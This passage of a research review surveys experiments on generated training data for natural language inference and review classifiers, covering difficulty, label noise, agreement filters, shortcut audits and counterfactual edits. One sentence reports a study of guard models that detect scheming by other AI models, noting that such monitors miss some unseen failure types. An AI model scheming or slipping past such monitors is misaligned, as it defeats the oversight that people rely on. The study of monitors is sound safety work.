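| WANLI | 89.3% | 61.3% | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| WANLI, MNLI and SNLI | 80.2% | 65.0% | 45.3% | 66.2% |
| PrismNLI | 92.4% | 73.7% | 57.0% | 74.3% |

Variety may not explain all of the 8-point gain over the best older mixture, because PrismNLI is also five times the size of WANLI and comes from a much stronger generator. The researchers compared steered with unsteered generation only in mathematics, where performance levelled off at 50,000 to 100,000 problems with ordinary few-shot prompts or personas but kept improving beyond that with steering.

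The evidence for varying the domain falls between the evidence for varying wording and the evidence for varying reasoning in strength. Training on General-NLI, which covers 38 domains, was associated with better results on varied text, and Stacey and Rei's pairs helped on genres they didn't cover, but neither study varied the number of domains alone. Adding more kinds of data doesn't always help with unfamiliar cases. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, classifiers that flag harmful or misaligned behaviour by other models. Adding more kinds of failure to their training data reliably improved detection of scheming, but it had little effect on detection of other unseen kinds of failure or made it worse.

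## Experiments that vary the difficulty of generated examples

A generated training set can cover many topics and still contain only easy examples. If a classifier fails on out-of-distribution tests because the test examples are hard, harder training examples may help it more than further variety would. But raising the difficulty usually also produces more wrong labels.

For NLI, the most direct experiments are by Stacey and colleagues, published in final form in March 2026. They fine-tuned three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R) on 10,000 human SNLI pairs, then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing up to 1,500 of the pairs. They averaged each score over five runs and used no out-of-distribution data to choose settings.

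Six of the eleven OOD test sets are classed as challenging because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on each. They are WANLI, COPA-NLI, INLI-I and the three rounds of ANLI. COPA-NLI asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a situation. In INLI-I, the premise implies the hypothesis without stating it. In one pair, neighbours whisper as a woman drops litter on her own lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects her property. The five easier sets are the two halves of MNLI, the fact-checking set FEVER, the science statements of SciTail, and INLI's other pairs.

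### Harder human pairs and harder generated pairs

Stacey and colleagues tried four ways of picking or building harder pairs from the rest of SNLI:

- Uncertainty sampling takes the pairs on which the fine-tuned baseline is least sure of the label.
- Difficulty scoring asks the model, before fine-tuning, to rate each pair from 1 to 10, and takes the highest ratings.
- Misclassified sampling takes pairs that the fine-tuned baseline gets wrong.
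- Concatenation joins three hypotheses written for the same premise. The combined label is contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and otherwise entailment.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's label probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y$$

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.94. The maximum for three labels is 1.10. Entropy replaces the variability used in data maps because variability requires predictions from every training epoch, which the vendors don't provide. Of the three models, only GPT-4o-mini returns the probabilities needed to compute entropy.

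The researchers asked the model to write pairs about 51 subjects or kinds of text, from song lyrics to orders given on a submarine. "Short and simple" pairs have a one-sentence premise, and "long and simple" pairs have a four-sentence premise. For "long and complex" pairs, the prompt also required the hypothesis to depend on more than one part of the premise. To write a contradiction, for example, the model picked two sentences from the premise, then contradicted one while mentioning something related to the other. In an invented example, the premise mentions that a ferry leaves at nine and that it has a café, and the hypothesis is "The ferry with the café leaves at noon." A classifier that checked only whether the ferry has a café would miss the contradiction.

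The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini after each kind of replacement.

| Replacement pairs | SNLI | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Human, uncertain | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Human, rated difficult | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Human, three hypotheses joined | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Human, misclassified | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Generated, short and simple | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% |
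| Generated, long and simple | 92.5% | 58.4% | 82.5% |
| Generated, long and complex | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |

All three kinds of generated data helped on the easier sets, but only the complex pairs helped on the harder ones too, by 1.3 points. Longer premises alone didn't help on the harder sets. Uncertain human pairs gave the best result on the harder sets but added less than a point on the easier ones. Stacey and colleagues conclude that ordinary generated pairs are too simple and that developers should prompt for complexity.

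### A few test sets account for most of the changes

The apparent harm from short, simple pairs comes almost entirely from one test set, INLI-I, where accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. On the other five harder sets, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average. INLI-I consists of implied entailments, so a classifier that becomes stricter about what counts as entailment will lose accuracy on it. Simple generated entailments may make classifiers stricter because they tend to restate the premise. Complex pairs left accuracy on INLI-I unchanged and raised it on the other five sets by 1.5 points on average, only slightly more than simple pairs did.

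Half of the gain from simple pairs on the easier sets comes from SciTail, where the score rose from 72.6% to 81.7%. For Gemini, the SciTail score rose by 11 points and scores on the other four easier sets hardly changed. Most of the gain from uncertainty sampling came from COPA-NLI, and the overall gain on the harder sets shrank from 1.45 points to 0.94 when the researchers increased the number of runs from five to twenty. The twenty-run result is more reliable because the baseline's scores on COPA-NLI, INLI-I and SciTail have standard deviations of 2.3 to 4.3 points between runs.

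Stacey and colleagues also tested on MNLI pairs that earlier work had sorted into easy, ambiguous and hard. Training on short, simple pairs raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 59.3% to 64.4%, more than any other method, but lowered it on the ambiguous ones from 80.9% to 77.6%. Training on complex pairs raised accuracy on the hard pairs by less than a percentage point. So simple training examples can help with hard test examples, perhaps because they expose the model to kinds of text that SNLI lacks.

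### Comparison with other models and with no fine-tuning

The benefit of complex pairs depended on the model.

| Model and training data | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted only | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, human pairs | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short and simple pairs added | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, long and complex pairs added | 60.9% | 82.2% |
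| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted only | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, human pairs | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short and simple pairs added | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, long and complex pairs added | 68.7% | 83.5% |
| Command R, human pairs | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Command R, short and simple pairs added | 56.5% | 83.6% |
| Command R, long and complex pairs added | 58.2% | 83.8% |

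In these rows, "added" means that the generated pairs replaced human ones. Training with complex pairs improved Gemini on all six harder sets. Command R did worse on the harder sets when trained with either kind of generated data. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini trained on pairs they had written themselves, while Command R trained on GPT-4o-mini's because it was too slow to generate its own. With only three models, the experiment can't show whether this difference matters.

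On the harder sets, prompting GPT-4o-mini or Gemini still beat fine-tuning it. On the easier sets, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini with the best generated data scored just 0.3 points above prompting it. Most of the gain from the generated pairs came from recovering accuracy that the model had lost through fine-tuning on SNLI. That loss grew with more SNLI data. Fine-tuning on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 human pairs gave 81.0%, 79.6% and 79.2% on the easier sets, although accuracy on SNLI itself kept rising. Fine-tuning Gemini, by contrast, improved its accuracy on the easier sets even without generated data.

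If generated pairs help because they make up for the narrow range of photo captions, they should help less when the human data is already varied. Stacey and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o-mini on MNLI, whose training pairs cover five genres. The gain on the easier sets almost disappeared (85.6% with human pairs, 85.9% with complex pairs). On the harder sets, complex pairs still raised accuracy from 56.8% to 58.3%, but about two thirds of that gain again came from INLI-I.

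The choice of classifier matters more than any of these changes to the data. DeBERTa-large, an encoder trained on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI pairs, scored 48.4% on the harder sets and 79.5% on the easier ones, and RoBERTa-large scored 42.6% and 76.9%. The worst fine-tuned language model in the table above scored 8 points higher than DeBERTa-large on the harder sets. These experiments did not test whether harder generated pairs help small encoders.

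### Harder examples have more wrong labels

The researchers read 50 of the examples that each method selected, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and compared each label with one team member's judgement. The last two columns below combine these findings with the accuracy results, assuming that the replaced 15% of pairs have the error rate found in the sample and the rest have SNLI's.

| Source of the pairs | Difficulty | Wrong labels | Wrong labels in the whole training set | Change on harder sets, in points |
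|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 3.84 | 4% | 4.0% | baseline |
| Generated, short and simple | 3.40 | 4% | 4.0% | −0.8 |
| Human, rated difficult | 4.44 | 16% | 5.8% | +0.8 |
| Generated, long and complex | 4.52 | 12% | 5.2% | +1.3 |
| Human, uncertain | 5.26 | 24% | 7.0% | +1.5 |
| Human, misclassified | 5.92 | 54% | at most 11.5% | −0.2 |

Accuracy on the harder test sets rose as the generated examples got more difficult, until more than half of the selected labels were wrong. The samples are small (4% is two wrong labels and 12% is six), and NLI labels are partly a matter of opinion, so some "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the increase in wrong labels from 4% to 54% is too large to come from sampling or one reader's judgment.

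Keeping the hard examples while dropping the mislabelled ones is difficult because the two groups overlap. A third of the uncertain pairs were also in the misclassified set. When Stacey and colleagues kept only uncertain pairs that the baseline had labelled correctly, accuracy on the harder sets dropped back to 59.5%, so the gain had depended on pairs the baseline got wrong. Raising the share of uncertain pairs in the training set from 15% to 30% and 45% didn't help on those sets either, with accuracy at 59.4% and 60.2%. Accuracy on the easier sets rose slightly, to 81.3% at the highest share.

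Concatenating hypotheses requires no new labelling, because the rule derives the combined label from existing ones, but errors in those labels can carry over. If 4% of SNLI labels are wrong, the chance that at least one of three is wrong is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, though not every such mistake changes the combined label.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measures how much wrong training labels reduce accuracy. Its classifier, an encoder called Laya, picks one of several named options for a message, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 training messages, and the trained classifier was right on 86.9% of new messages from the same generator. Khan and Misri then corrupted some of the training labels and retrained the classifier.

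| Wrong labels in the training set | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 |
| 20%, each swapped for the option most easily confused with it | −7.4 |

The loss at 10% is smaller than the uncertainty in a single run. Confusable mistakes caused a loss more than twice as large as random ones at the same rate, as the theory of consistent mistakes predicts. Language models seem to make many mistakes of this kind. When a model from another family relabelled the test messages, it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels, and in about half of its disagreements over a choice between options, it chose the confusable one. Khan and Misri identified the confusable options from the test messages themselves, which may exaggerate the gap between confusable and random mistakes.

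By this measure, most of the methods Stacey and colleagues tried added too little noise to do much damage, since 4% to 7% of the labels in their training sets were wrong overall. The comparison is rough because Khan and Misri tested in-distribution and mostly with one run per condition, and a few wrong labels on the pairs that contradict a shortcut could do more harm out-of-distribution than the same number spread at random. A developer who trains entirely on hard generated data would also lose the protection of having 85% ordinary human pairs. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels stop improving earlier, as the data grows, than those trained on human labels, and that using a larger model to write the labels doesn't make the classifiers' predictions more stable.

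### Discarding pairs on which predictions disagree

Stacey and colleagues tried to limit the noise in generated pairs with the agreement filter described earlier, which keeps a pair only if all eight predictions match. If the model gives a pair the same label 95% of the time, the chance that all eight agree is 0.95⁸, or 66%. At 80%, the chance is only 17%, so the filter removes most ambiguous pairs.

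It helped anyway, but only with the complex pairs.

| Generated pairs | Harder sets, unfiltered | Harder sets, filtered | Easier sets, unfiltered | Easier sets, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs written for MNLI's genres | 58.6% | 58.9% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Long and complex | 58.6% | 60.9% | 82.6% | 82.2% |

The gain of 2.3 points again comes mainly from INLI-I, where accuracy rose from 50.3% to 61.4%. On the other five harder sets, the filter added 0.5 points on average, though it lowered accuracy on WANLI by 2.4 points. The model probably switches most often between "entailment" and "neutral" when an inference is implied, so training on unfiltered data may give the classifier an unreliable boundary between those two labels. If so, the filter would be useful for applications that depend on implied meaning but would help very little with simple pairs.

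Khan and Misri used a version that required fewer resources. In a second pass, they gave the model the message and the options without the intended answer, and kept the message only if the model picked that answer. After this check, the labels still differed from the outside model's on 3.5% of messages. The trained classifier got 40% of these disputed messages wrong, compared with 12% of the others, so the messages with the least certain labels were also the hardest to classify.

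### Matching the training data to the test

Writing examples in the test set's own domains didn't help more than writing them in other domains. Stacey and colleagues compared their short, simple pairs, on subjects outside the test domains, with pairs that GPT-3 wrote for the MNLI genres in Stacey and Rei's earlier experiments. GPT-4o-mini relabelled the GPT-3 pairs. Accuracy on those genres was 87.9% with the unrelated subjects and 87.8% with the matching ones. Since an older model wrote the matching pairs, weaker text could have hidden a small advantage from matching the domains. But the matching pairs also improved accuracy more on the MNLI genres they didn't cover than on the ones they did, which agrees with what Stacey and Rei found with small classifiers.

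Matching the difficulty of the test is a separate question, and studies of it conflict. Most of the evidence comes from human-written questions and large language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained or prompted models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using science, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data provides:

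$$\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}$$

The measure is the share of the accuracy gain from training on hard data that a model also gets from training on easy data, with accuracy always tested on hard questions. If a model scores 50% without this training, 60% after training on hard data and 58% after training on easy data, the measure is 80%. It was between 70% and 100% in most of the experiments. The experiments also found that easy data can be the better choice when hard data costs more or has noisier labels. They were motivated by *scalable oversight*, the problem of training a model on tasks whose answers people can't reliably check.

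Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of thousands of language models, with a method from educational testing that gives every model an ability *θ* and every question a difficulty *β*:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is 2 higher has an 88% chance. The researchers divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training carried over best to neighbouring levels and less well as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than without fine-tuning. Neither the easiest nor the hardest level gave consistent improvements across the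 whole range.

The two studies mostly define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues found that such measures have little relation to what is difficult for models. The strongest correlation they report is 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in one mathematics dataset, where the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08. Questions that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for a model, and training on those would help prepare it for a hard test. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with one model-based measure. For a classifier, the safer inference from both studies is to include a range of difficulties. The results on generated pairs are consistent with that, since even the uncertain pairs worked best as a small share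 of the training set.

### Asking a generator for ambiguous examples

Stacey and colleagues raised difficulty by specifying how the hypothesis should relate to the premise. In a September 2026 study, Lago and colleagues asked the generator for difficult examples directly. Their most explicit prompt showed it film reviews that a classifier had labelled correctly every time, sometimes or never, and asked for reviews that would be challenging but not impossible to classify. As reported earlier, such requests didn't change the difficulty of the output consistently. The trained classifiers' scores are consistent with this. The table averages the published scores for six open generators with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

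| Prompt | Film reviews (in-distribution) | Yelp reviews (OOD) | Emotions in tweets (in-distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 39.6 | 47.0 | 34.7 |
| With two human examples | 33.9 | 43.4 | 36.3 |
| With examples of differing difficulty | 40.2 | 43.3 | 37.4 |
| With an explicit request for ambiguous cases | 39.6 | 43.8 | 38.9 |
| Human data, for comparison | 58.1 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

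On Yelp, the plainest prompt gave the best average. Individual results vary widely, so a three-point difference is only weak evidence that the elaborate prompts hurt, but there is no sign that they improved robustness. On the emotions dataset, scores rose with each more elaborate prompt. Part of that gain may come from the human examples in those prompts, which were drawn from the same source as the test set.

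Lago and colleagues then selected examples by difficulty after generation rather than before. They trained RoBERTa-large on one third of each dataset at a time, chosen by where the examples fell on a data map. Besides confidence and variability, they used *correctness*, the share of training epochs in which the classifier predicted the right label. The columns for generated data below show averages over four generators with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

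| Training examples | Generated: film reviews | Generated: Yelp | Human: film reviews | Human: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.6% | 39.8% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Random third | 32.6% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Highest confidence | 26.3% | 24.2% | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Highest correctness | 38.8% | 39.8% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| Highest variability (ambiguous) | 32.9% | 34.0% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| Intermediate | 36.2% | 42.1% | 49.8% | 50.3% |
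| Lowest confidence | 26.6% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Lowest correctness | 34.1% | 33.6% | 30.2% | 36.5% |

The easiest third of the human reviews was as useful as the whole set, but the easiest third of the generated reviews was nearly useless, with a Yelp score close to the 20% a classifier gets by giving every review the same rating out of five. Very easy generated reviews apparently teach a classifier little that carries over to real ones. Selecting by correctness worked much better than selecting by confidence. With only a few epochs, many examples tie for perfect correctness, so the easiest third by correctness probably includes some reviews that took longer to learn as well as trivial ones.

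Ambiguous examples had no advantage over a random third in either kind of data, unlike in the experiments of Swayamdipta and colleagues on NLI and pronoun puzzles. This may be because of the task: reviews are hard to place on a five-level scale mostly because neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, so training on more borderline cases may add label noise without teaching a useful distinction. The averages for generated data are also unreliable. In six of the 28 runs on a third of the data, the Yelp score was exactly 20.0%, which suggests that training failed altogether.

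The difficulty of a generated example also depends more on the classifier than the difficulty of a human-written one does. When Lago and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with three other encoders, some generated reviews became easier or harder to learn, in a pattern that suggests the changes came from quirks of the particular network. A developer who selects generated examples with one classifier and trains another may therefore lose some of the benefit.

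Language models are also unreliable judges of difficulty. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o was told to make its programming problems hard and wrote 385 of them, then rated 384 "medium". It had rated most real hard problems "easy". It isn't clear from the ratings whether the generated problems were too easy or GPT-4o misjudged them, but either failure would undermine a pipeline that asks a model for hard examples and then relies on its scores. This may be why difficulty scoring helped Stacey and colleagues less than entropy, which comes from the classifier's own behaviour.

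### Aiming generation at the classifier's weak points

A developer could go further and generate examples of whatever the current classifier is least sure about. Dobhal and Singh (2026) tested this in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* with a model that outlines camouflaged animals in images. They grouped 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters, measured the model's uncertainty on each cluster, and added 1,000 generated images to the training set, taking more from the clusters where the model was least certain. Over 103 training runs, this did no better than choosing the images at random. On the main test, with eight runs per condition, the gain was 0.0024 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the minimum they required to call it real.

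Their controls make the null result informative. Allocating the images by the model's true error on the test set, which no developer could know in advance, also gave no detectable gain. Favouring the clusters on which the model was most certain gave slightly higher average scores than the other conditions, but the difference was within noise. A targeted set differed measurably from a random one, but only because it drew heavily on a few clusters. Sets that drew just as heavily on clusters chosen without regard to uncertainty differed in the same way.

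The result may not carry over to NLI, where uncertainty sampling picked individual human pairs instead of whole clusters and produced a small gain. But text studies should still include the same kind of comparison. A set aimed at weak points is both targeted and concentrated, so comparing it only with a random baseline doesn't separate the two effects.

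## Stress tests for shortcuts learned from generated examples

Generated examples can be varied, difficult and correctly labelled and still contain shortcuts. A generator that has learned from human-written NLI pairs has probably learned their patterns too, such as reusing the premise's words in an entailed hypothesis. Its output tends to be less varied than human text, so it may repeat those patterns more consistently than people do. A classifier trained on that output would rely more on word overlap. The problem would not show up on an ordinary test set, because the shortcut works there.

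### Whether generated pairs entrench word overlap

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this prediction with Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on MNLI twice, once as a classifier and once as a generator that writes a premise and hypothesis for a given label. The generator produced 1,819,813 pairs, which the researchers did not filter for quality or check for correct labels.

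Zhang and Pavlick took six versions of the classifier, trained on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, and trained each one on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 more. These were human pairs from MNLI, randomly chosen generated pairs, or a deliberately biased selection of generated pairs. In the biased sets, the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in all of the entailment pairs and in none of the others. They expected the random generated pairs to raise accuracy on MNLI and lower it on HANS.

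That pattern appeared only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The classifier that had trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the number of generated pairs. In most settings, human pairs helped more on HANS than generated ones, or did less harm. As expected, the biased sets pushed accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs that have full word overlap but are not entailments.

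The researchers' counts of pairs with full overlap help to explain why the random generated pairs did so much less damage.

| Label | Generated pairs | With full overlap | MNLI pairs | With full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 631,992 | 24,360 (3.85%) | 130,541 | 2,139 (1.64%) |
| Neutral | 562,822 | 690 (0.12%) | 130,573 | 69 (0.05%) |
| Contradiction | 624,999 | 1,504 (0.24%) | 130,608 | 172 (0.13%) |
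| Entailment's share of overlapping pairs | | 91.7% | | 89.9% |

Full overlap is 2.35 times as common among generated entailments as among human ones, so the generator exaggerated the habit. But it also wrote about twice as many overlapping pairs with the other two labels, so entailment's share of the overlapping pairs barely rose. In a random set of 73,080 generated pairs, the overlap rule would be right for about 940 pairs and wrong for about 90, compared with about 400 and 45 in a human set of that size. Generated data therefore gives the classifier roughly twice as much evidence both for and against the shortcut. The largest biased set, by contrast, had 24,360 pairs that supported the shortcut and none that contradicted it.

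The smaller gap that remained on HANS may have other causes. Some generated labels were probably wrong, and HANS scores can vary widely between identical training runs. The experiment covers only one shortcut and one generator. That generator had learned to imitate MNLI, so it had human counterexamples to copy. A generator that works from a prompt can add its own shortcuts, as GPT-3.5 did when it put words such as "only" into yes/no questions whose answer was "no".

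### An audit of WANLI

Liu and colleagues checked whether WANLI, a dataset of pairs written by GPT-3 and labelled by people, has the artifacts found in MNLI. They balanced the labels and trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the classifier's gain over guessing was about half as large on WANLI as on MNLI.

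WANLI's premises also give some information about the label, since a classifier that received only the premise scored 42.9%. In MNLI, the premise alone gives none, because each premise comes with one hypothesis for every label. GPT-3 wrote each WANLI premise and hypothesis together, so the label of the examples in its prompt could influence both.

Liu and colleagues also looked for single words that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. WANLI has such words, but apart from "not" and "no" they mostly differ from MNLI's, and it is harder to see why words like "second" and "was" go with a particular label. The researchers suspect that these associations come from the prompts, which had slightly different wording and different examples for each label.

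Similarity between premise and hypothesis is also a weaker cue in WANLI than in MNLI. In MNLI, entailed hypotheses are usually closest in meaning to their premises, followed by neutral ones and then contradictions, so a classifier can guess the label from similarity alone. In WANLI, the three groups overlap much more, and similarity barely separates neutral pairs from contradictions.

Fewer familiar artifacts may be one reason classifiers trained on WANLI were more accurate on out-of-distribution tests, but the audit can't show this, because WANLI differs from MNLI in many other ways. Liu and colleagues also note that some researchers doubt whether such artifacts threaten robustness. If the artifacts do, a developer needs to audit each generated dataset separately, because HANS and similar tests target habits of human writers and wouldn't reveal that a classifier relies on the word "second".

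### Filtering out pairs with label cues

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, used a statistical test of this kind to decide which generated pairs to keep. Their best-known dataset is Z-Aug, which Liu and colleagues compared with WANLI. For a feature *x*, such as a word, and a label *l*, the test computes

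$$z(x,l)=\frac{\hat p(l\mid x)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs that contain the feature, *p̂* is the share of them with label *l*, and *p₀* is one third, the share expected if the feature has nothing to do with the label. If a word occurs in 900 pairs and 40% of them are contradictions, *z* is 4.2. If it occurs in only 90 pairs and 40% are contradictions, *z* is 1.3, which could easily be due to chance.

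The filter builds a dataset in batches. Before each batch, it finds the features most strongly associated with each label in the data accepted so far, and it rejects any new pair that has one of the features found for that pair's label. The features are single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a classifier given only the hypothesis.

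The generator was GPT-2, fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI. When it was fine-tuned on SNLI, the filter rejected about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues took this as confirmation that the generator learns shortcuts, and they warned that adding its unfiltered output to the human data would strengthen those shortcuts. But this rejection rate is weak evidence that generated pairs are worse than human ones, because the filter also rejects many human pairs.

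To waste fewer generated pairs, the researchers trained the generator again on human pairs that passed the filter, and penalized it for the words that had made other pairs fail. They then discarded generated pairs if a classifier gave the intended label a low probability. The table shows BERT's accuracy, averaged over five runs. "Hard" MNLI pairs are those that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and the adversarial suite tests for several known weaknesses.

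| Training data | Pairs | MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS | Adversarial suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 383K | 83.9% | 76.4% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| MNLI and filtered generated pairs (Z-Aug) | 744K | 84.7% | 79.0% | 62.6% | 74.3% |
| Both sources, each filtered separately | 741K | 82.5% | 78.9% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| Filtered MNLI, then generated pairs filtered to fit it | 744K | 82.6% | 78.9% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

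Filtering the human data as well gave the largest gain on HANS, 13.3 points, but lowered accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. When the human data was left unfiltered, the gain on HANS was 8.2 points and accuracy on MNLI rose slightly. Apparently, adding new pairs only partly dilutes the shortcuts in the human data. HANS scores had standard deviations of up to 6 points, so the differences between the three filtered versions are less certain than the gain all three showed over MNLI.

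The main comparisons do not include a training set with the same number of unfiltered generated pairs, so some of the gain may come from having nearly twice as much data. Stronger classifiers gained less. For RoBERTa-large, Z-Aug added 2.9 points on HANS and 0.3 on the hard pairs.

### Editing pairs so that the label changes

A filter can only remove cues that its designers thought to measure. Counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ by a small edit but have different labels, avoid this limit. Features that both examples share, including shortcuts, can't predict which label is right, so the classifier has to learn from the edit. Developers of safety classifiers use the same idea when they add harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones.

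In *Tailor*, Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a T5 model to rewrite a sentence according to instructions about who did what to whom. It can turn "the doctor comforted the athlete" into "the athlete comforted the doctor". They applied this swap to SNLI hypotheses, using the original sentence as the new premise and the swapped one as the new hypothesis. The two sentences have nearly the same words, but the first does not entail the second. The researchers added 10,987 such pairs to SNLI, about 2% of its size, and trained RoBERTa-base with 20 random seeds. They also tested pairs that an earlier method had made with fixed sentence patterns.

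| Training data | SNLI | HANS | HANS, entailments | HANS, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 30.5% |
| With pattern-based swaps | 91.0% | 67.5% | 95.8% | 39.2% |
| With Tailor swaps | 91.1% | 70.5% | 81.3% | 59.7% |

The classifier gained 29 points on the pairs where the overlap shortcut fails, but lost 18 on those where it works. Some of the improvement therefore comes from answering "entailment" less often when the words overlap, whether or not that answer is correct. With the pattern-based swaps, the classifier improved less but lost only about one point for every three it gained.

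Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, had GPT-3 make more varied edits. They selected ambiguous SNLI pairs with a data map, split each premise into phrases, and blanked out one phrase at a time. GPT-3 then filled the blank so that the unchanged hypothesis became true, false or merely possible. Simple rules removed edits that copied the prompt, overlapped too much with the hypothesis or relied on a common negation word. Finally, a DeBERTa classifier checked how much the edit had raised the probability of the new label:

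$$\Delta=p(l'\mid P',H)-p(l'\mid P,H)$$

If the new label *l′* has probability 0.05 with the original premise *P* and 0.90 with the edited premise *P′*, Δ is 0.85 and the edit has probably worked. Human annotators gave the intended label to 83.1% of a sample of the edited pairs, compared with 82.6% for counterfactual pairs that people wrote. The generated edits were also far less repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 0.23 against 0.79. GPT-3 did worse than people at producing contradictions, which was also its weakness in WANLI.

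Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on DISCO's 75,000 examples and on several alternatives. The stress test in the table uses NLI pairs with added noise and distracting phrases. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Stress test | Hard MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 549K | 73.1% | 72.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| All of SNLI and WANLI | 652K | 87.4% | 67.4% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
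| All of SNLI and Z-Aug | 1,142K | 68.3% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Part of SNLI | 100K | 65.8% | 69.5% | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| Part of SNLI and Tailor | 192K | 55.8% | 62.7% | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Part of SNLI and human counterfactuals | 108K | 65.5% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 72.8% |
| Part of SNLI and DISCO | 165K | 70.1% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| DISCO | 75K | 70.7% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| WANLI | 103K | 89.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
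| WANLI and DISCO | 178K | 87.4% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Adding DISCO to part of SNLI improved every score. A model trained on this mix beat one trained on all of SNLI on eight of the study's ten tests with under a third as many pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. The human counterfactuals helped little, but there were only 8,330 of them, so the comparison is better evidence of how many edits a generator can supply than of their quality.

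Tailor's pairs made the classifier much worse here, unlike in Ross and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the pairs made up almost half of the training set here but only 2% of it in theirs. When Liu and colleagues added about 92,000 Tailor pairs to all of MNLI, accuracy on HANS rose by one point. A narrow type of edit seems to be useful only as a small share of the training data.

A stricter test gives credit only when the classifier labels both members of a counterfactual pair correctly. On pairs that people wrote, the classifier trained on part of SNLI scored 59.1%, and adding DISCO to its training data raised this to 64.1%. The classifier trained on WANLI scored only 30.5%, although it was the best on HANS. The human pairs are edits of SNLI captions, so WANLI's different style and labelling conventions may account for some of this low score.

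### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

No training set in the table is best on every test. WANLI has the best HANS score and the worst stress-test score, and adding Z-Aug to SNLI raised every score shown except HANS. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to rely on others that nobody has identified.

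Joshi and He (2021) make the most detailed version of this objection in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to produce a contradiction. The two examples differ only in the verb, so they teach the classifier to look at verbs and ignore the rest. If another hypothesis says "three children" instead of "two", that classifier may miss the contradiction. The edit has made the number look like a shortcut, although the number is a legitimate reason for the label.

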